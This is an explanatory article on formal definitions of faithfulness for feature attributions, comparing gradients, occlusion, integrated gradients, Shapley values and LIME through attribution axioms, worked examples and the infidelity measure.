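# Faithfulness of feature attributions: formal definitions, their relation to attribution axioms, and the conflict with stability and plausibility

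## Feature attributions, attribution axioms and the informal idea of faithfulness

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a numerical score for its contribution to that output. Most feature attributions are post-hoc explanations, which means they explain an already trained model without changing it. An attribution is faithful, roughly speaking, if its scores reflect what the model does. Researchers have formalized this idea in several conflicting ways. They also disagree about whether an attribution can be faithful, stable (nearly the same for nearly identical inputs) and plausible (convincing to the people who read it) at the same time.

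Suppose a bank uses a model f to turn an application x, a list of numbers such as income, debt, missed payments and age, into a credit score f(x). If the bank turns an applicant down and she asks why, an attribution might give −40 points for missed payments, −15 for debt and +10 for income. These numbers depend on a baseline x′, a reference application whose values count as the absence of each feature. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on whatever she cannot change, so that her age scores zero and the explanation covers only what she can change. Using the bank's average customer as the baseline would also be legitimate, but it would give her a different explanation of the same refusal by the same model.

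### How the main methods compute a score

The simplest score is a derivative. The gradient attribution gives feature i

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x,

the rate at which the output changes as that feature moves and the others stay put. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied derivatives of this kind to image classifiers and presented them as a saliency map, a picture of the areas that bear on one class.

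Occlusion removes a feature outright and records how far the output falls:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by x′ᵢ).

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) the "feature" is a patch of a photograph, and removal means covering it up.

Gradients of real networks are noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed one pixel's derivatives along a short line between two images that no human could tell apart. The derivatives swung sharply, although the network classified every image on the way correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over m copies of the input with random noise added:

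φ = (1/m) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, average the gradient as well, but along the straight line from the baseline to the input, and then multiply by the distance travelled. They call the result integrated gradients:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

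The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint cost among players. In an attribution the players are the features. They switch from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in random order, and a feature's score is the average jump in the output at the moment it switches. With d features,

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

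where v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present. A great deal hangs on v. Sundararajan and Najmi put the absent features at their baseline values. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, whose method SHAP made Shapley values popular in machine learning, define v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. The two can differ badly. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model that computes y² and ignores x, on data where a large x always comes with a large y. Knowing x then gives y away, and the conditional version awards x a score of 11.25, exactly as much as y. The baseline version gives x nothing. A bare function with no data attached leaves only the baseline version.

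LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple model to the complicated one. It switches features off at random, records the outputs, and looks for the linear function g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g).

The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²) shrinks as the sample z gets further from x, and Ω penalises complexity, for instance by allowing at most ten features. The coefficients of g are the scores. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts flu. Sneezing and headache count for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

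### One function, four answers

The function

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁²x₂,

explained at (1,1) against the baseline (0,0), is small enough to check by hand. Its output is 3 at the input and 0 at the baseline. In between, f(1,0) = 2 and f(0,1) = 0.

The partial derivatives are 2 + 2x₁x₂ and x₁², so the gradient at (1,1) is (4, 1). Removing x₁ takes the output from 3 to 0 and removing x₂ takes it from 3 to 2, so occlusion gives (3, 1). Integrated gradients integrates the derivatives along the points (α, α), where they are 2 + 2α² and α². Integrating from 0 to 1 gives (8/3, 1/3). The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be switched on. If x₁ is switched on first, it adds 2 and x₂ then adds 1. If x₂ is switched on first, it adds 0 and x₁ then adds 3. The averages are (5/2, 1/2).

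| Attribution | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Split of the term 2x₁ | Split of the term x₁²x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 1 | 5 | (2, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Occlusion | 3 | 1 | 4 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | 8/3 | 1/3 | 3 | (2, 0) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| Shapley value | 5/2 | 1/2 | 3 | (2, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |

All four methods treat the term 2x₁ alike. They differ on x₁²x₂, which adds 1 to the output when both features are present and nothing when either is missing. The Shapley value depends only on the output at the four on/off combinations, where x₁²x₂ and x₁x₂ are equal, so it splits the 1 evenly. Integrated gradients also depends on the values in between, where the two terms differ, and it gives x₁ twice as large a share of the 1 as x₂.

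SmoothGrad and LIME have settings, and their answers move with them. SmoothGrad gives (4, 1 + σ²) on average, so a user who adds more noise also adds credit for x₂. Suppose LIME receives each of the four on/off combinations once and fits a linear function with an intercept and no complexity penalty. Its scores are then (2 + p, p), with p = 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). As σ grows, p falls towards 1/2 and the scores approach the Shapley values; as σ shrinks, p rises towards 1 and they approach the occlusion scores. Anyone who sets the kernel width is therefore choosing between two rival explanations, quite possibly without knowing it. (The match with Shapley values at large σ is peculiar to two features. Lundberg and Lee derived the weighting that produces them for any number.)

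The gradient also measures a different kind of quantity from the rest of the table. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a forecast of someone's capital in ten years, 1.05·a + 10·b, where a and b are the sums she puts into two investments. If she wants to know where to put her next dollar, she needs the per-unit scores, 1.05 and 10, which rank the second investment higher. If she has $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second and wants to know where the forecast of $115,000 comes from, she needs the contribution scores, $105,000 and $10,000, which rank the first higher. Each contribution score is a per-unit score times the feature's distance from the baseline. Both rankings are correct because they answer different questions. The refused applicant has the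 same two questions, what to change and what counted against her.

At (1,1), every distance from the baseline is 1, so per-unit scores and contributions are equal, and the gradient can be listed in the same table as the other scores. At (2,1), they differ. The gradient there is (6, 4), the gradient times the distance is (12, 4), and the output is only 8. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), which introduced a numerical measure of unfaithfulness called infidelity, recommends comparing scores only with others of the same kind.

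### The axioms

Looking at the results is a poor way to choose among the four rows because, as Ancona and colleagues point out, people favour the explanation they expected. Deleting pixels and observing the output can also mislead, because the damaged image may resemble nothing in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues instead used axioms, which are properties that one can require of an attribution method before seeing any of its results.

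Completeness, which game theorists call efficiency, requires the scores to account for the whole change in output:

Σᵢ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x′).

This matters most when people use the attribution values themselves, as with a model that sets insurance premiums from credit records. For the running function, the attributions should sum to 3 − 0 = 3. Those from integrated gradients and the Shapley value do. The gradient's attributions sum to 5, and occlusion's sum to 4 because occlusion counts the full interaction twice, once for x₁ and once for x₂.

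The dummy axiom requires φᵢ = 0 if f does not depend on xᵢ. The sensitivity axiom requires φᵢ ≠ 0 if the input x and the baseline x′ differ only in feature i and f(x) ≠ f(x′). The gradient violates sensitivity. For example, let f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays constant, so the derivative at x = 2 is zero and the feature gets no attribution, even though changing it changed the output. Any method that satisfies completeness and gives zero attribution to unchanged features also satisfies sensitivity.

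Linearity requires the attribution of a weighted sum of models to be the same weighted sum of their attributions, φ(a·f + b·g) = a·φ(f) + b·φ(g). All four methods in the table satisfy it, so the last two columns add up to the scores. Symmetry requires φᵢ = φⱼ if swapping features i and j never changes the output of f and the two features have equal values in both the input (xᵢ = xⱼ) and the baseline (x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ).

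Implementation invariance requires that if f(x) = g(x) for every x, then φ(f) = φ(g), even if the two networks are built differently. Methods that pass scores backwards through a network layer by layer tend to violate it. Sundararajan and Najmi show this for Deep SHAP, a fast approximation from Lundberg and Lee's paper, on the product x₁x₂x₃ with every feature at 1 and a baseline of 0. The scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, but 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if it computes x₁(x₂x₃).

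Lundberg and Lee use a slightly different set. Local accuracy is f(x) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ over the features present, which is completeness with φ₀ as the output when every feature is absent. Missingness gives a score of zero to a feature that is absent from the input to begin with. Consistency compares two models, with value functions v and w:

if w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(w) ≥ φᵢ(v).

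A feature must not lose credit if its effect grows or stays the same whatever other features are present. Lundberg and Lee claim that only the Shapley value has all three properties. Sundararajan and Najmi disagree, and their counterexample also applies to the running function. If the features always switch in the same order, with x₁ first, the scores are (2, 1). These sum to 3, and absent features get nothing. Each score is one of the feature's possible jumps, so it cannot fall when all of those jumps grow. The three properties therefore do not single out the Shapley value. Symmetry has to be restored as a requirement, as in the 1985 theorem by H. P. Young on which Lundberg and Lee built.

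These axioms together do not single out one method. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy completeness, dummy, sensitivity, linearity, symmetry and implementation invariance, yet they give different scores, (8/3, 1/3) and (5/2, 1/2). Sundararajan and Najmi note that when features vary continuously, infinitely many methods satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity and symmetry. To narrow these to one, they require that a feature's units not matter and add one further axiom. If that axiom is that raising a feature never lowers its score when the model's output never decreases with that feature, only the Shapley value satisfies the full set. If it is instead that scores are proportional to feature values whenever the model depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero, only integrated gradients does. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), integrated gradients gives 180 and 36, and the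 Shapley value gives 170 and 46. Both pairs sum to 216, and the function itself provides no basis for choosing between them.

The axioms therefore do not define a correct explanation. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call them meaningful sanity checks but object that they leave out correctness. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That conclusion seems premature, because attributions can be checked against a specific change in the input. Setting x₁ back to zero lowers the output by 3, so as a measure of that effect, a score of 5/2 is off by 1/2 and a score of 4 is off by 1.

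Papers use the same terms for different things. Sundararajan and colleagues use "sensitivity" for the sensitivity axiom and "sensitivity(b)" for the dummy axiom. Smilkov and colleagues call the gradient itself a sensitivity map. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) use "sensitivity" for how much an explanation changes when the input changes, which is a stability property unrelated to the axiom. "Completeness" is also called "summation to delta", and elsewhere in explainability research it can mean that an explanation covers all of a model's behaviour. "Consistency" can mean either Lundberg and Lee's axiom or the steadiness of an explanation. Ancona and colleagues call per-unit scores "local" and contributions "global", while most authors use "global" for explanations of a whole model.

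### What "faithful" means before anyone formalises it

The usual informal definition comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about language models. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the true reasoning process of the model. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to humans. The two can separate completely. A text generator that has learned from human-written explanations will produce fluent and sensible reasons for a prediction, with no guarantee that they have anything to do with how the model arrived at it. Jacovi and Goldberg's worrying case is a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual grounds. They also rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness, on the grounds that someone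 who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation. (Whether plausibility is worth aiming for at all is a separate dispute.)

That definition depends on what "reasoning process" means. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the ways researchers tested for faithfulness, which they report without necessarily endorsing. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. For feature attributions, this amounts to implementation invariance. It is questionable as a claim about reasoning, because two programs can sort the same list by quite different procedures. An attribution that satisfies implementation invariance can be faithful to the function a network computes, but it cannot distinguish between two ways of computing that function. Another assumption is that a model reasons similarly about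 similar inputs when its decisions on them are similar, which is why some authors treat an unstable explanation as unfaithful.

The remaining assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Heat maps and score lists depend on this assumption, but it is false for the running function. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 3, removing x₂ lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 3. To predict all three removals, the scores would have to satisfy φ₁ = 3, φ₂ = 1 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 3, which is impossible. Ancona and colleagues proved more generally that the scores from occlusion, integrated gradients and three related methods predict the removal of every subset of features only if the model behaves linearly.

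Jacovi and Goldberg expect this sort of failure everywhere, since an explanation simpler than the model must lose something. They object to declaring a method unfaithful because of one counterexample, since every method will eventually fail such a test. They want faithfulness to come in degrees, so that a method can be called faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. But measuring the degree of faithfulness requires deciding which changes to the input count. At (1,1), the gradient's (4, 1) is the best linear predictor of the effect of very small changes, but it is off by 1 when x₁ is removed. Occlusion's (3, 1) is exact for removing either feature alone and off by 1 for removing both. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value are exact for removing both features but wrong for removing either one alone.

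## Faithfulness as agreement with the model's local behaviour

The narrowest definitions of faithfulness consider only very small changes to the input. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) takes this approach for classifiers that are differentiable in continuous features. Qualitative faithfulness requires the sign of a feature's score to match whether raising the feature raises or lowers the output, and quantitative faithfulness also requires the score's size to reflect how much the output changes.

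### Getting the sign right

Let s = (s₁, …, s_d) be the scores at input x, and let x + h·eᵢ stand for the same input with h added to feature i. The scores are locally qualitatively faithful if there is some distance δ > 0 such that, for every feature i and every h between 0 and δ,

if sᵢ > 0, then f(x − h·eᵢ) < f(x) < f(x + h·eᵢ), and

if sᵢ < 0, then f(x − h·eᵢ) > f(x) > f(x + h·eᵢ).

If a bank's attribution gives income a positive value, a slightly higher income must raise the credit score and a slightly lower income must reduce it. Global qualitative faithfulness requires the same inequalities for every change h that the feature's range allows.

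These inequalities place no restriction on a score of zero, so a method that gave every feature zero would satisfy them trivially. The strong version closes that gap. Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, who carried the definitions over to networks of arguments that support or attack one another, state it for changes of any size and add a third condition:

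if sᵢ = 0, then f(x + h·eᵢ) = f(x) for every h.

For the running function 2x₁ + x₁²x₂ at (1,1), all four methods satisfy the local condition: a small increase in either feature raises the output, and every method gives both features positive scores. At (1, −1.5), the methods disagree. The output there is 0.5. Raising x₁ to 1.1 lowers it to 0.385, and lowering x₁ to 0.9 raises it to 0.585, so a locally faithful score for x₁ cannot be positive. The gradient gives x₁ a score of −1. Against the baseline (0,0), occlusion gives it 0.5, integrated gradients 1 and the Shapley value 1.25, so all three are locally unfaithful. With x₂ at −1.5, the output rises as x₁ goes from 0 to 2/3, then falls. The three baseline methods reflect the net rise between x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, while the gradient reflects the downward slope at x₁ = 1.

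### A classifier with no globally correct sign

Potyka, Yin and Toni use a classifier with one feature to show why the global condition is often out of reach:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x²)).

The output is 0.5 at x = 0 and rises towards 1 in both directions. A positive score at x = 1, where the output is about 0.73, would require every smaller x to give a lower output, but the output at x = −2 is 0.98. A negative score would require every larger x to give a lower output, but the output at x = 2 is also 0.98. A score of zero contradicts neither inequality, but the strong version rules it out because the feature affects the output. No attribution method can satisfy the strong version here, because a single sign cannot describe an effect that changes direction.

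The running function has the same problem if x₁ can be negative. Its output is 3 at (1,1) and 8 at (−4,1), so a positive score for x₁ is not globally faithful. If neither feature can be negative, the output never decreases as either one increases, and all four rows of scores at (1,1) are globally faithful. Global faithfulness therefore depends on the range of inputs as well as the formula.

Three results connect these definitions to the gradient. The proofs are short.

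*The gradient is locally qualitatively faithful.* The derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the limit of (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x))/h as h goes to zero. If that limit is positive, the ratio is positive for every h close enough to zero, so the output moves in the same direction as the feature. If the limit is negative, the output moves in the opposite direction.

*For monotonic models, the gradient is globally qualitatively faithful.* Suppose a model is monotonic in feature i and ∂f/∂xᵢ is positive at x. The model must then be non-decreasing in that feature, so a small increase in the feature raises the output and further increases never lower it. The same argument works for decreases and for negative derivatives.

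*Every locally qualitatively faithful method agrees in sign with the gradient wherever both are nonzero.* If a method gave feature i a positive score where the derivative was negative, the output would have to both rise and fall for the same small increase in the feature. The two can differ when one of them is zero. The function x³ is increasing at x = 0 although its derivative there is zero, so a positive score is locally faithful. A method may also return zero where the derivative is positive, because the local condition does not constrain zero scores.

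The strict inequalities also imply the dummy axiom. If the model ignores feature i, no value of h changes the output, so neither inequality can hold and the score must be zero. In *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2026) replace "less than" with "less than or equal to" in their version of local faithfulness. A feature with no effect then satisfies the inequalities whatever its score, so the dummy axiom no longer follows.

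### Getting the size right

For the quantitative definition, let h be a vector of changes to all the features at once. The scores predict that the output will change by s·h = Σᵢ sᵢhᵢ, and the error of that prediction is

e_s(h) = f(x + h) − f(x) − s·h.

The scores are locally quantitatively faithful if e_s(h)/‖h‖ goes to zero as h does, which means the error shrinks faster than the change that causes it. It is not enough for the error itself to go to zero, because that happens for every continuous model, whatever the scores are, as Kampik and colleagues point out in their setting.

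At (1,1), raising x₁ alone by h changes the example function's output by 4h + h². The gradient predicts a change of 4h, an error of h², while the Shapley value predicts 2.5h, an error of 1.5h + h². When h shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, the gradient's error divided by h falls from 0.1 to 0.01, while the Shapley value's falls only from 1.6 to 1.51 and stays above 1.5 however small the step.

Potyka, Yin and Toni prove that the gradient alone is locally quantitatively faithful. That it qualifies is simply what differentiability means. To see that nothing else does, write g for the gradient and subtract the two errors:

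e_s(h) = e_g(h) + h·(g − s).

If both errors vanish relative to ‖h‖, so does h·(g − s). When h is a positive multiple of g − s, h·(g − s)/‖h‖ equals ‖g − s‖ however small the multiple is, so the ratio can go to zero only if s = g.

Local quantitative faithfulness therefore conflicts with completeness. At (1,1), where per-unit scores and contribution scores coincide, the only quantitatively faithful scores are 4 and 1. These sum to 5, but completeness requires a sum of 3, so no attribution of the running function can satisfy both there. A linear model avoids this conflict because its slopes are the same everywhere between baseline and input.

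Potyka, Yin and Toni also claim that any attribution other than the gradient rests on a worse approximation of the classifier, in the sense that e_g(h)/e_s(h) goes to zero as h does. This is correct with one feature, but a check independent of their paper shows that the claim needs a restriction when there are two or more. If h is orthogonal to g − s, then h·(g − s) is zero and the two errors are equal, so their ratio is 1 wherever they are not zero. For example, the gradient (4, 1) and the Shapley value (5/2, 1/2) differ by (3/2, 1/2), which is orthogonal to the direction (1, −3). Moving in that direction from (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.7) changes the output from 3 to 3.047, while both attributions predict 3.1.

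The Shapley value can even predict the output better than the gradient does. If x₁ rises to 1.1 and x₂ falls to about 0.775, the output is 3.137, which the Shapley value predicts exactly, while the gradient predicts 3.175. There are also smaller changes for which the Shapley value is exact and the gradient is not. They lie along a curve that approaches (1,1) in the direction (1, −3), so they occur at every smaller scale.

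The claim holds along any fixed straight line that is not orthogonal to g − s, because h·(g − s) shrinks only in proportion to h, while e_g(h) shrinks faster. This includes changes to a single feature on which the two attributions disagree. For worst-case errors, the claim holds without exception. The ratio of the gradient's largest error within distance r of the input to any rival's largest error over the same region goes to zero as r does. Within 0.1 of (1,1), the gradient is off by at most about 0.017, and the Shapley value is off by as much as 0.17. The uniqueness theorem still holds, because it needs only one direction in which the rival does badly.

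### The logistic-regression experiment

Potyka, Yin and Toni tested existing attribution methods by training logistic-regression models on three datasets and comparing each method's scores with the models' true weights. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the features in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. The gradient's correlation was 1.000 on every dataset, and LIME's was between 0.976 and 1.000. SHAP's correlations were 0.166, −0.073 and 0.272.

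The gradient could hardly have lost. For a logistic regression with weights w and output p, the gradient is p(1 − p)·w, a positive multiple of the weights at every input, so it always puts the features in the same order as the weights. LIME has a similar advantage, since its scores are the slopes of a fitted line. (They may still need rescaling. According to *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023), LIME standardises the inputs before it fits the line, so each coefficient has to be divided by that feature's standard deviation to give a per-unit score.)

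SHAP computes contribution scores relative to the average. The same 2023 paper shows that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions fᵢ, the score of feature i is fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ over the data. Logistic regression is such a model if one explains the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the probability, so SHAP should return wᵢ·(xᵢ − average of xᵢ). Suppose the weights are 3, 2 and 1 and an applicant's distances from the averages are 0.1, −1 and 1.5. Her contribution scores are then 0.3, −2 and 1.5. These scores are exactly right, but their rank correlation with the weights is −0.5. Dividing each score by the corresponding distance recovers the weights.

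So the low correlations do not show that SHAP computed anything incorrectly, because even a correct implementation would produce correlations far below 1 whenever the features' distances from their averages vary. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) had already used a different reference for logistic regression, the weight times the feature's value. In its example, a model has two features with equal weights of 0.422. At the input (1, 0), only the first feature adds to the log odds, so the correct scores are 0.422 and 0, whereas the two scores would have to be equal if the weights were the reference.

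SHAP's results were also mixed by that measure. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on logistic regression and naive Bayes models over 20 datasets. They found that the accuracy of both methods varied widely, and that the rank correlation with the correct scores was sometimes small or negative. LIME was more accurate than SHAP when they measured similarity by Euclidean distance or cosine. But their correct scores for logistic regression measure each feature from zero, while SHAP measures it from the average, and these baselines coincide only if the data have been centred. They also found that preprocessing had a large effect on accuracy, especially for logistic regression. A mismatch of baselines would produce such an effect, though it may not be the only cause.

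The experiment does show a risk in reading contribution scores as directions of effect. If a model always favours higher income, an applicant with a below-average income will still get a negative SHAP score for income. The score correctly indicates that her income counted against her, but she would be wrong to conclude that a higher income would hurt her application.

### When the gradient is zero and the feature matters

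The main objection to making the gradient the standard of faithfulness is that it can be zero, or nearly so, for a feature that matters a great deal over a larger range. The flat stretch of 1 − max(0, 1 − x), where the gradient violates the sensitivity axiom, is one case. Confident classifiers supply many more. At x = 4, the classifier 1/(1 + exp(−x²)) gives an output within about one ten-millionth of 1, and its derivative is less than one millionth. Setting x to zero would halve the output. A user who wanted to know why the classifier was so sure would learn from the gradient that its only feature hardly counts. (Explaining the log odds would help here, since they equal x² and have a derivative of 8. The definitions apply equally to either output and do not settle which one to explain.)

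In 2024, Potyka, Yin, Toni, Kampik and Čyras replied that the gradient measures something fundamentally different from removal or the Shapley value. It measures the effect of changing a feature slightly, while the others measure the effect of the feature being present at all. On this view, a near-zero derivative at x = 4 is correct, because small changes there have almost no effect. They also conceded that a zero derivative can mean either that the feature has no local effect or that its effect changes direction at that point. The classifier above shows the second case at x = 0, where the derivative is zero but a step in either direction raises the output.

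This defence of the definition works, but it concedes a lot. Kampik and colleagues themselves describe a case where they think small scores could mislead. An argument with an initial strength of 0.5 has n supporters, each at full strength, and under their rule its final strength levels off towards 1 as n grows. With ten supporters, the final strength is about 0.995. The Shapley value gives each supporter a score of about 0.05, and these scores add up to the whole increase. The derivative for each supporter is only about 0.001, and so is the effect of removing it, because the other nine already bring the final strength close to 1. Ten scores of 0.001 add up to about 0.01, which leaves almost all of the increase unexplained.

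Kampik and colleagues tested four methods (removal, a variant that first cuts whatever supports or attacks the argument, the Shapley value and the gradient) under five rules for combining arguments. Only the gradient is locally faithful, either qualitatively or quantitatively, and this holds under all five rules. Only plain removal satisfies what they call counterfactuality: if an argument has a positive score, removing it must lower the output. Only the Shapley value gives scores that add up to the total change.

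No method can always satisfy all of these requirements, because they sometimes conflict. In one of their examples, the strength of an argument a depends on the strength of another argument e. Without e, a has strength 0.5. As e gets stronger, a's strength falls to about 0.37 and then rises again. Just past the turning point, strengthening e strengthens a, so a locally faithful score for e must be positive. But removing e also strengthens a, so counterfactuality requires a negative score. The running function has the same conflict at (1, −1.5), where the derivative for x₁ is −1 and removing x₁ lowers the output by 0.5.

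By 2026, some of the same researchers had stopped treating local faithfulness as a general requirement. Yin and colleagues state that they do not consider it essential, and use it to tell methods apart. They recommend the gradient for studying small changes, removal for a counterfactual reading, and the Shapley value for accounting for the whole difference.

Their experiment shows that a gradient can correctly describe the chosen output and still give a low score to a feature that can change the prediction. They took the records of 5,278 defendants from COMPAS, a dataset of reoffending-risk assessments, and planted a bias in the labels. They moved 70% of the African-American defendants labelled low risk to medium, and around 70% of those labelled medium to high. They then trained a small neural network on the altered data. For one African-American defendant whom the network rated medium,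 changing only the recorded race switched the rating to low. But the gradient of the medium-risk output gave race a score of −0.0175, the smallest of the eight features. In the gradient of the difference between the medium and low outputs, race scored 0.2764, the largest of the eight. Over 141 such defendants, using the difference improved the average rank of race from 5.16 to 2.62.

A likely reason is that the planted bias pushes some people into the medium category and others out of it, and these effects offset each other in the medium output. Race also takes only two values in these data, so a derivative with respect to it describes a tiny change that no defendant could undergo. The case for local faithfulness is weakest for such features.

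### How small is small

The local definitions set no minimum for δ, so the sign of a score may be right only within a distance far smaller than any change that matters to a user. Adding the ripple −0.001·sin(10000·(x₁ − 1)) to the running function changes the output by at most 0.001, but it changes the gradient at (1,1) from (4, 1) to (−6, 1). By the uniqueness theorem, −6 is now the only quantitatively faithful score for x₁, even though raising x₁ by more than about 0.0002 still raises the output. Potyka, Yin and Toni accept this sort of consequence because they think an explanation should be stable only where the model is.

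Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this point in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They assume that, before seeing the explanation, a user knows the model's output at x and a class of functions the model belongs to. An explanation is informative if it narrows the candidate models to a less complex set, meaning one less able to fit random labels. If the class is all the differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, the gradient at a single point is never informative. The proof uses ripples like the one above. One can take the function that best fits a given set of random labels and bend it very close to x, so that it has the required gradient at x but keeps its values at the labelled points. The same result holds for functions that stay within any fixed margin of a straight line.

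The result reverses when we know more about the model. If we know the model is linear with bounded weights, its output and gradient at one point determine the entire function. The gradient is also informative if we know the function's slopes and curvature are small, or if the developer vouches that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input. The gradient is still faithful under the theorem, but someone who knows nothing else about the model cannot conclude anything from it about what the model does even a short distance away.

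More recently, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance. The scores must predict the effect of every intervention in the family to within the tolerance, and the model's training must have covered inputs altered in those ways. For the running function at (1,1), with a tolerance of 0.02, the gradient is faithful for all changes up to a distance of 0.1 but unfaithful for the removal of x₁, where its prediction is off by 1. Infidelity also lets the user choose the changes, but it averages the squared errors over them, whereas this definition limits the error for each one.

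## Infidelity: how it is defined, minimised and computed

A limit on every error lets one bad prediction fail an attribution that is otherwise accurate, whereas an average is more forgiving. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the infidelity of an attribution φ at an input x as

INFD(φ) = E[ ( I·φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ].

I is a random vector of amounts to subtract from the features, so x − I is the altered input. The difference f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual fall in the output. The product I·φ = Σᵢ Iᵢφᵢ is the fall the scores predict, so φ must hold per-unit scores. E averages the squared gap between the actual and predicted falls over the perturbation distribution, from which the user draws I. Lower infidelity is better, and zero means the scores correctly predict the effect of every perturbation that can occur.

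Suppose an attribution gives a loan applicant's credit score 2 points per thousand dollars of income and −10 points per missed payment. Removing $5,000 of income and one missed payment gives the perturbation I = (5, 1), for which the attribution predicts a fall of 5·2 + 1·(−10) = 0 points. If her credit score actually falls by 3 points, the squared error for this perturbation is (0 − 3)² = 9.

Yeh and colleagues started from a measure by Ancona and colleagues, who set a group of features to zero and correlated the sum of those features' scores with the fall in the output. Yeh and colleagues replaced the correlation with a squared error, which is easier to minimise. Doubling every score usually changes the squared error but leaves the correlation unchanged.

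In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) break infidelity down into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with x, how to judge the prediction for each, and how to combine the judgements. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle any of these choices, so whoever runs the test has to justify them for the particular use.

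### The perturbation decides which method wins

Yeh and colleagues want I to represent "meaningful perturbations of interest", and they suggest several:

- The difference to a baseline, I = x − x′, removes every feature at once.
- A subset of that difference removes some features and leaves the rest alone.
- A noisy baseline, I = x − (x′ + ε) with ε random and averaging zero, allows for the baseline being slightly wrong.
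- Several baselines make x′ itself random, so that an applicant could be compared with many other customers.
- Square patches, for images, remove a block of neighbouring pixels. Removing scattered pixels takes away little information, because the pixels around them show much the same thing.

The running example, f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + x₁²x₂ at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), shows how much this choice matters. Removing x₁ lowers the output by 3, removing x₂ lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 3. The gradient (4, 1) predicts drops of 4, 1 and 5. If the three removals are equally likely, the gradient's infidelity is (1² + 0² + 2²)/3 ≈ 1.667. The other entries are calculated the same way.

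| Attribution | Both features removed | One feature removed, equal odds | Any of the three removals, equal odds | Very small step in one feature, equal odds, divided by the squared step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (4, 1) | 4 | 0.5 | 1.667 | 0 |
| Occlusion (3, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients (8/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0.278 | 0.185 | 1.11 |
| Shapley value (5/2, 1/2) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 1.25 |
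| Lowest possible | 0 | 0 | 0.111 | 0 |

The last column divides by the squared step because the infidelity of any fixed attribution goes to zero as the step does. The model, input and scores are the same in every column, yet the gradient is the worst of the four methods in three columns and the best in the other. The Shapley value ranges from joint first to last.

The ranking also depends on squaring the errors. Over the three removals, the errors have sizes 0, 0 and 1 for occlusion; 1/3, 2/3 and 0 for integrated gradients; and 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for the Shapley value. Each set adds up to 1, so the three methods would tie if the sizes were averaged without squaring. Squaring puts the Shapley value ahead because it penalises large errors disproportionately. Yeh and colleagues mention that other loss functions would be possible.

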